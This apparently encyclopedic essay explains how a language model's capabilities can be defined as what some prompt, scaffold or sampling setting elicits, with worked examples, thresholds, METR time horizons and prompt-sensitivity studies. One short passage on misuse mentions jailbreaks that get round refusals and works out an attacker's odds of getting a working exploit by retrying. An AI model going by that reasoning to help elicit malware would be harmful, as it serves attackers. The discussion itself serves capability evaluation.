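# Defining a language model's capabilities as what some prompt can elicit

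## Models, prompts and the software around them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such networks. A model's capabilities are the tasks it can do, and people often argue in public about whether a model can, say, pass a bar exam or write a convincing phishing email. Those who say it "can" often mean that some prompt (the text that goes into the model), perhaps with extra software around it, would get it to succeed, even if the first prompt anyone tries does not. For years people used the word "capability" without defining it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that nobody had examined the notion. In the same year, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed the lack of a rigorous conception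 of capabilities as an open problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

### From a query to a score

Any definition has to start from what a model takes in and puts out, which is not quite text. It is tokens: short pieces of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The model proper is a function with a very large number of numerical settings, its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. It takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary, a high score meaning that the token is a likely continuation. The usual way to turn the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities is the softmax formula,

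$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that whoever runs the model picks. A sampling procedure then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the list, and the function runs again on the longer list. A few hundred rounds of this give a paragraph.

The pair 23 and 34 is one instance of the task of adding two-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin, who use the same task, call such an instance a query. To give a model this query, someone must first put it into words, for example as "What is 23 + 34?", and that string is the prompt.

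The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, and where it splits depends on the model family. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports token counts for five families of openly downloadable models. The number 99 is one token for Meta's Llama-3, two for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and three for Mistral and Microsoft's Phi, whose tokenizers put a separate token for a space in front. So one model can produce "57" in a single step, while another has to produce "5" and then "7". If 57 is the right answer, the second model's probability of giving it is the product $P(5) \times P(7 \mid 5)$.

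Producing a sum one digit at a time from the left causes little difficulty for 23 + 34, since the first digit is just 2 + 3. For 27 + 34, the first digit also depends on a carry from the last digits, whose sum the model has not yet produced. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports attempts to read the last digit of a three-digit sum from the internal states of Gemma and Mistral while they were producing the first digit. These attempts succeeded less than 24% of the time. The same method recovered every digit with high accuracy in Llama-3, which has to produce all three digits at once.

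The next step is sampling. In an invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens, and their scores after the prompt are 8 for "57", 5 for "58" and 4 for "47". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At a temperature of 2, they are 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The weights and scores are the same both times, but the chance that a single run gets the sum wrong rises from 6.4% to 26.4%. At temperature zero, the procedure takes the top token. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, notes that outputs still differ from run to run at this setting, for instance because providers process requests in batches.

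The last step is scoring. A success condition is the rule that decides whether an output counts as doing the task. Here the answer is 57, which is easy to score if the model outputs only a number, but harder if it outputs a sentence. An exact-match rule would mark "The sum is 57." as wrong. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which had models count repeated characters, scored the last valid integer in the output. That rule is reasonable, but it would mark "57, because 20 + 30 = 50 and 3 + 4 = 7" as wrong, since the last integer is 7.

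Different tasks need different rules for judging a model's output. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of a single token to determine multiple-choice answers, but runs generated code against unit tests, which check whether the program works. A bad rule can make a model look less capable than it is. Harding and Sharadin recount that GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because it had begun to format its code differently, and the success condition did not allow for the new format.

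### One query, many prompts

The same query can be put to a model in indefinitely many ways. "What is 23 + 34?" can be reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", translated into French, or preceded by a page of instructions on adding the tens first. Harding and Sharadin treat a prompting strategy as any function that turns queries into inputs. Most strategies are templates with blanks, such as "What is x + y?", but they don't have to be.

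The choice of template can determine whether a test measures arithmetic. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions, with prompts of the form "157 + 431 = 588; A + B =", so that the model only had to continue the pattern. Four open models from 2024 got between 98.5% and 100% of three-digit additions right, on sums chosen to involve no carrying. One of these models, given only "What is 23 + 34?", might continue with a second question, as a school worksheet would. That failure would be a result of the wording and very little evidence that the model can't add. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) includes several paraphrases of each prompt in its definitions for this sort of reason.

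What a person types is also rarely the whole of what the model receives. Software wraps each chat message in markers that show whose turn it is, and sometimes adds more. The evaluation prompts in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) show two versions. The tokenizer for the LLaDA-8B models adds markers only, while the one for Dream-7B also inserts a default sentence, "You are a helpful assistant." (Both are diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token, but ordinary chat models use the same kind of wrapping.)

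Commercial services can add text that the customer never sees. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and found that the model still received the current date. Over one week in December 2025, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, varied by up to 4%. Repeated runs on the same day gave identical scores, which is fairly good evidence that the date caused the variation. Strictly, then, two people who type the same question into such a service on different days are using different prompts.

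### Scaffolds, tools and learning from the prompt

A tool is a program the model can use, such as a calculator or a web browser, and a scaffold is the software that makes this possible. For the sum above, a scaffold could add a note to the prompt that the string "CALC(23+34)" will run a calculator. It would then scan the output for that string, run the calculator, paste "57" into the token list and start the model again. The model itself still only produces tokens. Scaffolds can also store notes between calls, check answers, or run the same query several times and return the most common result. What people call an AI agent is often a model that a scaffold runs in a loop with tools.

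In-context learning is when a model does a new task, or does a task better, because of information in the prompt. If the prompt is "3 ◇ 4 = 8; 5 ◇ 2 = 8; 23 ◇ 34 =", the intended continuation is 58, the sum of the two numbers plus one. A model that produces it has inferred the rule from two examples, but does not retain the rule afterwards.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which a prompt of any length leaves unchanged. Developers train the model further on new examples, and the result is a different function.

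### Where the model ends

A claim about what a model can do depends on what counts as the model, and it isn't obvious how much of the surrounding software and prompts to include. If a calculator counts as part of the model, then any model with a calculator attached can multiply ten-digit numbers. If the hidden system prompt counts, then the model changes whenever the company edits a sentence in that prompt.

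Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the core function from tokens to scores that its architecture and weights identify. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt and any scaffold as background conditions, comparable to the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. They do so mainly because researchers vary these things when they test a model and still talk about it as the same model. They acknowledge that the choice is largely a convention. It rests on a rule they call the fixed point perspective, which says that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations. Under this rule, anything an evaluator may vary while the weights stay fixed, including the budget of tokens and attempts, is a background condition.

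It is hard to say whether the tokenizer is part of the model or part of the software around it, because developers train a model with one particular tokenizer. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), small networks with the same architecture and data learned three-digit addition from scratch, and differed only in whether a number was one token or several. That difference affected both how they learned and how well they did the task. The tokenizer therefore helps determine the weights, but so do the training data, which nobody counts as part of the model. The vocabulary does seem inseparable from the function the model computes, since that function returns one score for each vocabulary entry.

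The same text can be split into tokens in different ways even when the vocabulary is fixed. A vocabulary that contains "57" usually also contains "5" and "7", so an evaluator can give the model either version. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that splitting the same programming problems differently can produce solutions that repeated sampling with the standard split misses, although ordinary sampling did better for the same number of prompt tokens. This supports Harding and Sharadin's decision to count tokenization as a condition.

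A calculator that the model calls by producing a string is a tool, and the evaluator can remove it. *IGC* (2025) instead describes a calculator module inside the language model. If every evaluation leaves that module in place, the rule makes it part of the model, even though its arithmetic may be just as exact and mechanical as the external tool's. Harding and Sharadin accept something similar for very complex scaffolds that chain many model calls together, which they would treat as creating a new model. Here the rule starts to conflict with the tight boundary. Using "model" only for the trained network, and "model with scaffold" for the rest, avoids the confusion, though it takes a few extra words.

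The phrase "all evaluations" also doesn't specify whose evaluations count. A company's engineers can remove the content filters and hidden instructions from its commercial chatbot, but an outside tester can't. The filters are therefore part of the model if only the outsider's tests count, but not if the engineers' tests count too. Including the engineers' tests seems better, because otherwise the same network would have different boundaries depending on who tested it.

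Some cases are hard to classify under any interpretation. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and mentions context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. A shorter context is plainly a condition. A quantised copy has slightly different weights, so strictly it is a different function, though a similar one. Hardware matters less. Harding and Sharadin set it aside because people don't normally make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that switching between three types of chip changed the accuracy of one small Llama model slightly less than changing the date did.

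### Who says "can"

Four people can agree that "this model can add two-digit numbers" and mean different things. The developer may mean that its engineers got near-perfect scores with the best prompt and scaffold they could find. An evaluator may mean that the model passed a test under a written protocol. A regulator may mean that someone could get the model to do it, and a user may mean that it will work with whatever prompt the user happens to type. Evidence can therefore support the developer's claim even when the model fails with the user's prompt.

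NAAIMES tells evaluators to settle the purpose of a test first, because their other choices depend on it. An evaluator comparing two prompts holds the other settings constant, while one measuring what a model is capable of looks for the conditions that bring out its best performance, since a prompt that suits the model badly shows little about what it could do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

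Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. A model may be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware with its help. A regulator who asks whether the model can create malware may well need to know whether people can create it using the model, and testing the model on its own won't show that.

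## The definition: a model can do what some prompt gets it to do

Under the existential definition, a model has a capability if some combination of prompt, scaffold, sampling method and budget gets it to do the task reliably. The model counts as capable even if one prompt works and ten thousand others fail.

That is still too loose to test. Whoever makes such a claim has to choose a set $B$ of conditions that count, a task $T$ (a collection of queries with a success condition), and a reliability threshold $\tau$, the share of queries on which the model must succeed. Let $s(M,b,T)$ be the success rate of model $M$ under conditions $b$, averaged over the queries in $T$ and over repeated runs. Then $M$ can do $T$, relative to $B$ and $\tau$, if

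$$\exists\, b \in B : \; s(M,b,T) \ge \tau$$

In words, at least one member of $B$ gives a success rate of $\tau$ or more. There is also a graded version, which reports the best rate instead of a yes or no:

$$s^*_B(M,T) = \max_{b \in B} s(M,b,T)$$

Readers can compare this number with whatever threshold they care about.

Enlarging $B$ can only add capabilities, because any prompt that passed before is still in the set and still passes. New prompts or tools therefore cannot overturn a finding that a model can do a task, though they may overturn a finding that it cannot. Raising $\tau$ can only remove capabilities. Changing the task can do either, because dropping hard queries raises the success rate and dropping easy ones lowers it.

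The mix of queries therefore matters a lot. If a model gets 99% of two-digit sums right and 20% of ten-digit sums, a test with equal numbers of each gives 59.5%, which is far from its accuracy on either kind. Anwar and colleagues suggest including the domain in the claim, by saying that model $f$ has capability $g$ over a set of inputs $A$, or $f|_A \approx g$. "Adds integers of up to three digits" is a claim of this form. Harding and Sharadin would match the queries to the use, so that a model meant mostly for reviews of romantic comedies is tested mostly on those.

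The best rate leaves out how much help the model needed to reach it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, sketches a measure of this help. For a given model, set of tasks and target success rate, the measure is the simplest scaffold that reaches the target. The idea has no measurements behind it yet, but it would distinguish between two models that both reach 91% when one needs a single sentence and the other needs several thousand lines of software.

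### Three prompts and a code tool

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator uses three prompts to test whether a model can multiply three-digit numbers. Prompt 1 just asks the question, prompt 2 also tells the model to write out its steps, and prompt 3 adds two solved examples. The evaluator then runs prompt 3 again and gives the model a tool that executes code.

| Conditions | Success rate | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% | Threshold 95% |
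|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | fails | fails | fails |
| Prompt 2 | 72% | passes | fails | fails |
| Prompt 3 | 91% | passes | passes | fails |
| Prompt 3 with code tool | 99% | passes | passes | passes |

With only the three prompts, the model can multiply at thresholds of 50% and 80% but not at 95%. An evaluator who didn't think of prompt 3 would report that the model can't multiply at the 80% threshold. When $B$ also includes the code tool, the model passes at all three thresholds.

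In the last row, though, the computer running the code does the multiplying. The definition allows this. Whoever chooses $B$ decides whether to include tools, and a sensible choice depends on the question. A bank that will always run the model with a code tool should include it, while a researcher who wants to know what arithmetic the network learned in training should not. Anwar and colleagues treat dividing credit between a model and its tools as an open problem, and suggest looking to game theory, which has methods for splitting a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

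They find the same difficulty inside the prompt. A model that can add can also multiply if the prompt explains and demonstrates, at length, how to multiply by repeated addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or teaches one. The existential definition doesn't distinguish between the two. The weights haven't changed and the prompt is in $B$, so the model can multiply. That seems right if the worry is what people could do with the model, but less satisfactory as an account of what the model learned in training.

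### One prompt for all queries, or one for each

The definition changes a lot depending on whether one prompt must handle every query or each query can have its own prompt. In another invented case, a test has 100 multiplication queries. Prompt A solves only the 50 in which the first number is even, and prompt B solves only the 50 in which it is odd. Each prompt scores 50%, so neither passes at a threshold of 80%. But choosing the better prompt for each query gives 100%.

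Logicians write the two claims with the same symbols in a different order:

$$\exists b\, \forall q : M \text{ solves } q \text{ under } b \qquad\qquad \forall q\, \exists b : M \text{ solves } q \text{ under } b$$

On the left, one set of conditions works for all queries. On the right, each query has conditions that work for it, perhaps different ones each time. The left claim implies the right one, but not the other way round. With success rates instead of perfect scores, the best single prompt can never beat the best prompt for each query:

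$$\max_{b} \, \underset{q}{\text{avg}} \; s(M,b,q) \;\le\; \underset{q}{\text{avg}} \, \max_{b} \; s(M,b,q)$$

The existential definition uses the order on the left. It asks for one set of conditions and then for reliability across the queries.

A short program could close this gap by sending prompt A if the first number is even and prompt B if it is odd. Since Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any function from queries to inputs, the program is a single strategy, and it scores 100%. But "any function" also includes one that multiplies the numbers itself and turns 23 × 34 into the prompt "Output 782." Under that strategy, every model that can copy a number would count as able to multiply. So $B$ needs some limit on how a strategy may use the query. One reasonable limit is that the evaluator must settle the strategy before seeing the test queries, and that the strategy must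 not work out the answers itself.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does something close to the first half of this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks. They choose these conditions before running the model on a separate, larger test set, with six independent runs per task, so the test queries don't influence the choice.

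Sometimes the order on the right is the relevant one. A criminal who wants one working piece of malware can try prompt A, test the result, and try prompt B if it fails, so the relevant figure is 100%. Someone who pastes the model's products into a spreadsheet without checking them can't tell which prompt was right for which row, and gets 50% with either prompt.

### From philosophy to machine learning

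Philosophers analysed "can" as a kind of possibility long before anyone applied the word to language models. David Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, proposed that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. For example, Lewis could speak Finnish, and an ape could not, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but he could not speak it given the further fact that he had never learned it. The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean*, gave a general account in which "can" means "is possible in view of" some body of facts, which the speaker often leaves unstated.

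When we ask what a language model can do, we hold its weights fixed, and $B$ specifies what may vary. A user who complains that a chatbot "can't" do something has usually also fixed the prompt, the product and how long they are willing to keep trying. Lewis's two answers about Finnish similarly differ in which facts are held fixed.

Without the reliability threshold, the definition would count lucky guesses as capabilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could answer any question correctly by chance, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would get a sum with a one-token answer right only about once in 100,000 runs.

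With that threshold added, the view is the existential definition, which they call the orthodox analysis and link to Lewis and Kratzer. It concerns general abilities, like being able to hit a home run, and not whether a player can hit one off the next pitch. (They state the analysis in order to amend it, by requiring also that the model be trying to do the task.)

Machine learning had a looser version of this definition by 2021. The developers of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, gave two sufficient conditions for a model to count as capable of a task. The first was that someone could get the model to do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on far less data than the original training used, or directly changing the network's internals, provided the technique drew on what was already there. The second was that the model could do another task known to require the original one. The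 developers wanted a way to say that Codex was capable of better code than it sometimes wrote, because it wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one.

The Codex conditions differ from the existential definition in two ways. First, they allow fine-tuning, which strictly produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin accept fine-tuning that takes few resources, but only as indirect evidence about the original model. Second, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. The proviso that a technique must draw on existing abilities rather than add new ones is also a little circular, because applying it requires some idea of what the model could already do.

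### Whether practitioners use this definition

Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who build and test models use the orthodox analysis as their working conception of ability. Their evidence is mostly how researchers behave, and they offer no survey. When researchers raise a model's score by adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning, they say the model could already do the task, not that it has changed.

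The lack of an agreed definition, which Anwar and colleagues listed as an open problem, counts somewhat against this. They describe an implicit view that a model has a capability if it does well on tasks of a certain type, which in practice means scoring high on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). That view doesn't involve a search over prompts. They also describe a dispute over whether models can reason about other people's beliefs. One group reports success, another publishes surprising failures to show that the ability isn't robust, and nobody has a formal way to settle it. Under the existential definition, new failures count only if they lower the success rate under the best conditions, so a failure with a different prompt doesn't count.

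Besides the domain view, Anwar and colleagues sketch two other conceptions that can conflict with the existential definition. Under the first, a model has a capability if some part of its network computes the relevant function, even if that part is never active. A model with an addition circuit that no prompt can trigger would be able to add under this conception but not under the existential definition. The second, borrowed from psychological testing, treats capabilities as statistical factors that explain why some models score higher than others across many tests.

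Harding and Sharadin's own paper also contains some contrary evidence. They report that HELM, a large evaluation project from 2022, deliberately used the same prompts for every model. The HELM team acknowledged that other prompts would give better results, but regarded prompts as user behaviour. People who believed a model's ability is whatever its best prompt shows would have had a reason to tune the prompts for each model.

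The claim looks right for people who test for dangerous or very advanced capabilities. METR's and NAAIMES's guidance on such testing both involve a search for good conditions, called elicitation. The evidence doesn't support the claim as a description of the whole field.

### Reasons to count the best prompt

Part of the case for the definition comes from linguistics and psychology, which distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin's example is an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in bad light. Those mistakes are a poor reason to say he has lost the ability, just as a model's failure on a confusing prompt is a poor reason to say it lacks one.

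In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows, using three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To find out whether a model has learned English agreement, for example, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Across four experiments, reading the probabilities directly generally gave results as good as asking, or better. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like plain continuation. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. The models are old, but this reasoning doesn't depend on which models were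 tested.

In the definition, reading the probabilities is one more member of $B$, but it isn't always available. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Outside testers lost some of their conditions, although the network was the same.

The existential definition uses the model's best performance as a stand-in for competence, without identifying competence with anything inside the model. How good the stand-in is depends on $B$. With only three prompts in the set, the verdict depends a good deal on those prompts. It would depend only on the weights, the task and the threshold if $B$ included every condition the weights allow, but nobody can test them all.

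Misuse is another reason to define capabilities this way. Someone who wants a model to write hate speech or malware picks the prompt, and won't pick the one from the safety test. This is why jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, work. Anwar and colleagues argue that risk assessment should rest on what a system can do in general, rather than on what it happened to do when tested.

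The threshold may also have to be lower in these cases. Harding and Sharadin note that for hate speech, people may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation at all. Similarly, if a model wrote a working exploit in 5% of attempts, an attacker who could check each one automatically would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one success in 60 independent attempts. A customer who needs invoices processed would have no use for a 5% success rate. The same model with the same prompt could reasonably count as able for the attacker's purposes and unable for the customer's.

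The definition also copes well with prompts that people discover late. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering improved results on many tasks when researchers began doing it widely in 2022, and it worked on models that already existed. If a capability were whatever the usual prompt of the day produces, those models would have gained abilities on the day a paper came out, with no change to their weights. It is more natural to say that the abilities were there and nobody had noticed. (This is weaker for a prompt that teaches a whole algorithm, where "gained" doesn't sound so strange.)

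Lastly, using the same prompt for every model can make a comparison unfair. If model X scores 40% with prompt 1 and 91% with prompt 3, while model Y scores 80% with both, a comparison that uses only prompt 1 ranks Y first. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model separately, because models have different weaknesses in following instructions. This measures X's ability better, but it is less useful to a customer who will only ever type prompt 1.

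### What the threshold does to a time horizon

METR's time horizons show how much depends on $\tau$ in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model on them with a scaffold, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%.

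For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. (METR says "at least" because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task set.) So the model can do tasks that take an expert two working days if "can" means succeeding half the time, but only tasks that take an expert a morning if it means succeeding four times in five.

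The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off. If $h_{50}$ is exactly 16 hours, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes makes $\beta$ about 0.84. The same curve would then cross 90% at about 71 minutes and 99% at about 4 minutes. The 99% figure shouldn't be taken seriously as a measurement. METR doesn't report one, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. In a set of 50 tasks, one task with a faulty success condition caps every model at 98%.

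Moving the threshold from 50% to 80% changes the Mythos horizon by a factor of at least 5. Errors in the human times could also have a large effect, but a smaller one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between human times of 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A fivefold gap between horizons of 3 and 16 hours is therefore a bigger difference in difficulty than one between 5 and 25 minutes.

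A 50% success rate can also come from quite different patterns of success and failure. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a threshold for the whole set, it could do these tasks half the time, while a threshold for each task would show that it could do a third of them very reliably. An attacker who retries until something works would do well on the mixed third but keep failing on the third where GPT-5 always failed, so the calculation above with 60 independent attempts doesn't apply to tasks like those.

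More recent figures are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its November update on how its staff use coding agents, estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If being able to do a kind of task means succeeding at least a third of the time, agents could do both kinds by October but neither in March. If it means succeeding at least half the time, they could do neither in either month. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These estimates come from actual work at OpenAI, not a search for the best conditions, so they don't show what the models could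 do with better prompts.

Occasionally the threshold makes no difference. In November 2026, METR published new evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Because the models had no successes, they fail at any threshold above zero under the conditions METR tried.

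## How much measured performance changes with prompt, tools and effort

Rewording questions tends to change a model's average benchmark score by only a few points, if the scoring is sound. Other changes, such as switching scaffolds, affect scores much more. One model's best scores under two scaffolds, published on the same day, were 37 points apart.

### Rewording questions and asking for reasoning

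In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 did better on many tasks when the prompt contained a few solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting. Step-by-step prompting followed in 2022. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such methods improved the scores of six models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The study used seven benchmarks with 308 to 1,000 test questions each, and started from the default prompts of HELM, a project that gives every model the same prompts.

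| Prompting method | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's default prompt | 60.5% |
| Same instruction in a different template | 61.4% |
| Different template plus a request to reason step by step | 66.2% |
| Prompts from two automatic optimizers | 66.3% |

An optimizer is a program that tries many prompts on separate practice questions and keeps the best. Here the optimizers' prompts performed almost no better than a plain request for reasoning.

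Some models gained far more than others. On MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning across many subjects, Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B went from 44.9% to 68.6% with its best prompt. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, went from 77.1% to 78.4%. Models that do this probably gain little from this kind of prompt.

Giving each model its best prompt changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which only went from 84.0% to 84.2%. On medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, which is really a tie given margins of about three points, but it had started 13 points behind. (Aali and colleagues picked the best of five prompts by their scores on the test questions themselves, which flatters every model a little.)

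*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that model rankings with optimized prompts agreed only weakly with rankings under default prompts. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was below 0.5. If there are no ties, that means more than a quarter of model pairs swapped places on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers eight models and 141 optimization runs on chess puzzles. After optimization, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had beaten it before.

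Optimizers also fail fairly often. Two of the optimizers in the chess study found no prompt better than the original, and one of the two that Aali and colleagues used lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. These failures don't lower a model's best rate, but they mean that the score reached with an optimizer's prompt is only a lower bound on it.

### How much of this is scoring

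In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring rules cause much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when they scored it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When a second language model instead judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the correct ones, Gemma-2's accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of half a percentage point. This change in scoring also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

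A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary rule already recognised equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable with that rule as with a judge.

*JudgeSense* (2026) replies that a judge is also sensitive to prompts, and that this sensitivity must be measured. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this by giving two OpenAI models two equivalently worded instructions for choosing the better of two responses. The majority verdict was the same under both wordings on 8 of 10 questions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other. Ten questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking one against a known answer. Human annotators also agreed closely with the judge in Hua and colleagues' study, so that study's result seems sound for questions with known answers.

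It fits the table above, where a different template added 0.9 points and the request for reasoning added 4.8. The first change is mostly wording, while the second makes the model do more work before it answers.

A model's average score can stay steady across prompt templates even when its answers to individual questions change a lot. When the annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult science questions, only 52% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and the rest were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Using the best single template would therefore improve the score little over the average template, but someone who could pick the best template for each question might improve it a great deal.

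### One instruction and clarifying questions

A prompt can also change what a model tries to do. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested whether models ask for missing information before they answer. They took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed the words that showed what the user wanted done. "Summarize this article" might become "work on this article". Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question in 1.6% of these cases. Adding a system prompt that encouraged questions raised the rate to 38.4%. When the requests also had details removed, the prompt raised the rate from 2.0% to 47.2%.

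Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already in the weights but suppressed. They are right that the model could already ask questions, but their other results make it doubtful that the prompt revealed an ability to tell when a question is needed. On the 250 complete requests, which the model should have answered directly, the same prompt raised the rate of asking questions from 1.6% to 42.8%.

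Suppose the task is to ask a question when the user's intent is missing and to answer when the request is complete. On equal numbers of both kinds of request, the model chooses correctly 50.0% of the time without the prompt and 47.8% with it, about the same as random guessing. On the vaguer version, the figures are 50.2% and 52.2%. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on which task the evaluator has in mind. Fine-tuning did much better, with questions on 88.4% of the requests with missing intent and only 5.2% of the complete ones, but it changed the model's weights.

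### Two harnesses for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human, not just on the share of games it solves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

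| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mostly in memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

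OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

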